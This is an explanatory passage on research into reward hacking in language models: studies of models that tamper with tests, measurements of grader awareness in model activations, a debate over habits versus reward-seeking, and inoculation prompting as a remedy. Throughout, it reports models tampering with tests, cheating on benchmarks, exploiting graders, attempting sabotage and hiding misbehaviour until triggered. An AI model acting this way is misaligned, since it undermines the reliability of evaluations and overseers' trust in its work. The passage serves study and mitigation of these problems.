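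A model could learn one reward hack without learning to seek reward from its grader more generally. To find out whether reward hacking and reward-seeking go together, Højmark and colleagues tested two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Both models had learned through reinforcement learning on programming tasks to tamper with the tests instead of solving the problem.

On short Python tasks where the feature was comprehensions or loops, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that hacked its tests. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points. The documents described preferences about coding style and never mentioned tampering, so the training had apparently taught something broader than how to tamper with tests. Redwood's staff also noticed more explicit reasoning about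 reward in the gpt-oss-120b version than in the Kimi one, which is consistent with its larger gap.

The method has several weaknesses. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times to get reliable results, so a small gap in a new model could reflect either little reward-seeking or a poor set-up. Models sometimes failed to recall the documents in more complex tasks. Differences in how believable the documents about each party are can distort the size of a gap, although they can't easily explain a change between checkpoints trained on the same documents. Fine-tuning might also alter a model in unintended ways.

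The tasks were mostly short, and the trend comes from a single training run. Since the checkpoints had no safety training, the results don't show how the released o3 would behave. Future models may become better at noticing implanted beliefs.

### Grader awareness inside Claude

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that Anthropic looked for thoughts about graders in the model's internal activations on coding tasks from its training. Anthropic took these measurements on another version of the model, which differs from the released one in important ways.

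The researchers mainly used a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into short text descriptions. For each transcript, they translated the activations at 50 random tokens. A Claude model then judged whether the descriptions indicated that the trained model was aware of a grader the transcript didn't mention. The Claude model also distinguished passive awareness, such as a belief that someone will score the work, from exploitative awareness, in which the trained model considers how to satisfy the grader.

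Awareness was common in environments that Anthropic had classed, based on their prompts and goals, as having a high risk of grader exploitation. Most of it was passive, and exploitative awareness occurred almost only in these environments. Both kinds became more common during training, especially passive awareness. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning flagged far fewer episodes.

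The translations can be wrong, so Anthropic compared them with simpler probes. These measure how closely an activation matches the difference between two prompts, one saying that the assistant is writing code and the other that it is writing code in training and will be graded. The two methods broadly agreed. A third method, which searches for individual features inside the network, found nothing usable.

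To test whether the model's awareness of being graded affects its behaviour, the researchers suppressed it by shifting the activations away from the "will be graded" direction. The model then became less likely to present minor decisions as judgment calls, advertise its own good conduct, and announce that it had followed the instructions. The reward for behaviour in these environments also fell, which suggests that graders had been rewarding these habits. Suppression mostly affected presentation, and the content of the solutions seemed largely unchanged. Anthropic saw no serious increase in misaligned behaviour.

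That result makes it less likely that the model behaves well only because it expects a grade. It is weaker evidence about whether thinking about graders teaches a model to exploit them. Anthropic notes that a direct test would strengthen the model's awareness of graders and look for more exploitative behaviour, but it did not run that test.

Awareness was low in transcripts of Anthropic's staff using the model, as one would expect if the model relies on clues specific to training. In another experiment, the researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real use. The three habits and the reward declined, but awareness fell only modestly, so the habits must also depend on other features of the prompt.

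### Fixed habits and the pursuit of reward

These findings have led to a dispute about how reinforcement learning has changed the models people use every day. Some commentators distinguish habits, which a model follows regardless of the evidence, from pursuit of reward, in which the model changes its methods when it learns that the grader rewards something else.

By this test, much of the model behavior that annoys users is habit. A model may explain accurately why a user dislikes its self-praise and then praise itself again in the next message. If it were trying to please that user, or even a judge of the user's satisfaction, it would stop.

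On this view, flexible pursuit appears mainly in contexts that look graded, such as benchmarks and exercises with a clear score. Højmark and colleagues report that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent program. Yet people use this model for ordinary programming and software design. If it treated every request as an exam, it would waste much of its effort looking for a hidden answer key and be far less useful. Supporters of this view also report that adding a numerical score to a task makes models try to maximise the score, while giving them the same criteria as guidance produces more sensible work.

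Researchers who study reward-seeking object that this relies too heavily on personal experience. They say that models also regularly hack rewards in everyday coding, and they cite the contrastive experiments as evidence that models adapt to what they think the grader wants. They also doubt that good behaviour on open-ended tasks shows that skills generalise without reward-seeking, because developers probably train on such tasks too, with language models as judges. A judge that applies many criteria is harder to predict than a set of tests.

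Those who stress habits accept the contrastive results and agree that some users encounter cheating. The two sides still disagree about how often models flexibly pursue reward in ordinary use, and what triggers it. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a certain kind of input, and Anthropic's lower readings in real use also suggest that context matters. But neither group measured how often released models pursue reward in everyday work.

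Work that looks like a graded exercise is also often long and unattended, which is a confounder because people who let agents run for hours report more cheating than people who check each step. An experiment could separate the effects of the score and supervision by giving a model the same tasks with and without a visible score, and independently varying how often a person checks in. If the score matters, the model should cheat more when it is visible, even in short, supervised sessions.

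### Changing the prompt used in training

When a grader rewards shortcuts, the best remedy is to improve the grader, but this may be expensive or impossible. Another approach is to change what the prompt says about the shortcut, so that the model associates the shortcut with an explicit instruction.

In the programming example, suppose the team adds the line "only the tests count here" to every episode that the program grades. The model can then tell the hidden standard from whether the line is present, so the test file no longer matters. The best policy takes the shortcut when it sees the line. A reviewer always grades the episodes without it, so honest work is best there. In real use, the line is absent and the model works honestly.

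This requires the team to know which episodes have the weak grader. If it adds the line to every episode, the model never trains without the line, and the outcome depends on how the model generalises. The methods below mostly rely on this kind of generalisation and differ in which prompt the model has at each stage.

| Method | When the answer is written | When the model is updated | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
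| Inoculation prompting with supervised training | Answers already exist | Prompt requests the unwanted behaviour | Normal prompt, or a request for good behaviour |
| Recontextualization | Prompt discourages the behaviour | Prompt permits it | Normal prompt |
| Inoculation prompting with reinforcement learning | Prompt permits the behaviour | Same prompt | Normal prompt |

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the supervised version in four settings. In one, they fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B on programming answers that all passed the given test by a shortcut. With an ordinary training prompt, the model learned the shortcut. When they used the training prompt to request code that works only on the given test, the model later wrote more correct solutions and fewer shortcuts. With two of the four wordings, it did better than before training, probably because it still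 learned from the examples how to follow instructions and write valid code. Unrelated instructions, such as avoiding a certain programming language, worked much less well, so the benefit didn't come simply from using different prompts in training and testing.

The other settings gave similar results. In one, a model learned to rate restaurant reviews from data in which every review mentioning ambiance was positive. Stating this pattern in the training prompt prevented most of the accuracy loss that otherwise occurred when the pattern was reversed. Inoculation also made a small model less likely to agree with wrong answers to maths problems, and made another model's replies to online posts less toxic.

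The wording of an inoculation prompt can matter a great deal. In the maths setting, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing a prompt that strongly produces the unwanted behaviour before training. In four of five cases, prompts that did this more strongly tended to bring more benefit later, with correlation coefficients from 0.57 to 0.90. The fifth model did not follow the instructions to begin with, so the rule could not help. In several experiments in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), the prompts often failed to produce the unwanted behaviour, possibly because the models refused harmful requests. A prompt to play a villainous advisor worked better.

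As a side effect, two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues examined became more willing to misbehave when asked to, and one of these also complied with more harmful requests in general. Early results suggested that the protection can weaken with longer training. The method also requires knowing about the unwanted behaviour in advance. Using the prompts on data without bad behaviour did not significantly harm task performance, although in one setting it made the model worse at following instructions.

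Inoculation also doesn't remove what the model has learned. In another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan and colleagues trained a model on insecure code with a system prompt that called it malicious and evil. With an ordinary prompt, the model rarely showed the broader misbehaviour that such training can cause. But the system prompt "You are evil" easily brought the misbehaviour back, and even prompts that only mentioned writing code brought it back to some extent. A team should therefore test an inoculated model with prompts that resemble the training text, since the problem may not appear with a normal prompt.

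Azarbal and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to reinforcement learning in a method called recontextualization. The model first writes answers under a prompt that discourages the unwanted behaviour, so most of them are good. It is then trained as if it had written those answers under a prompt that permits the behaviour. This teaches the model to behave well even when its instructions allow it to behave badly. In their experiments, the method reduced lying, sycophancy and special-casing of tests without any change to the reward.

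Recontextualization deliberately breaks the rule that the update should use the same context as the rollout. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.02 under the discouraging prompt used for generation and 0.2 under the permissive prompt used for training. The ratio k between training and generation is then 10, so a filter like the one in InftyThink+ would discard the token. The update is also no longer an unbiased estimate of the policy gradient for either prompt. Unless a team records both prompts, it won't be able to tell the intended mismatch from a mistake.

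In an Anthropic study from November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues applied inoculation to reinforcement learning on coding environments from the company's own training. They first gave a model knowledge of ways to exploit the graders. The model learned to use them, and then also misbehaved in ways the training had never rewarded, including attempts at sabotage. Safety training on chat-style prompts improved its behaviour in chat-style tests, but the problems persisted in agentic tasks.

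When the training prompt said that such exploits were acceptable, the model still learned to use them, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The permission therefore changed what the model inferred from being rewarded for a hack, but it did not fix the grader. Højmark and colleagues describe this technique, called inoculation, as only a partial remedy, citing later evidence that misbehaviour can remain hidden until a particular context triggers it.
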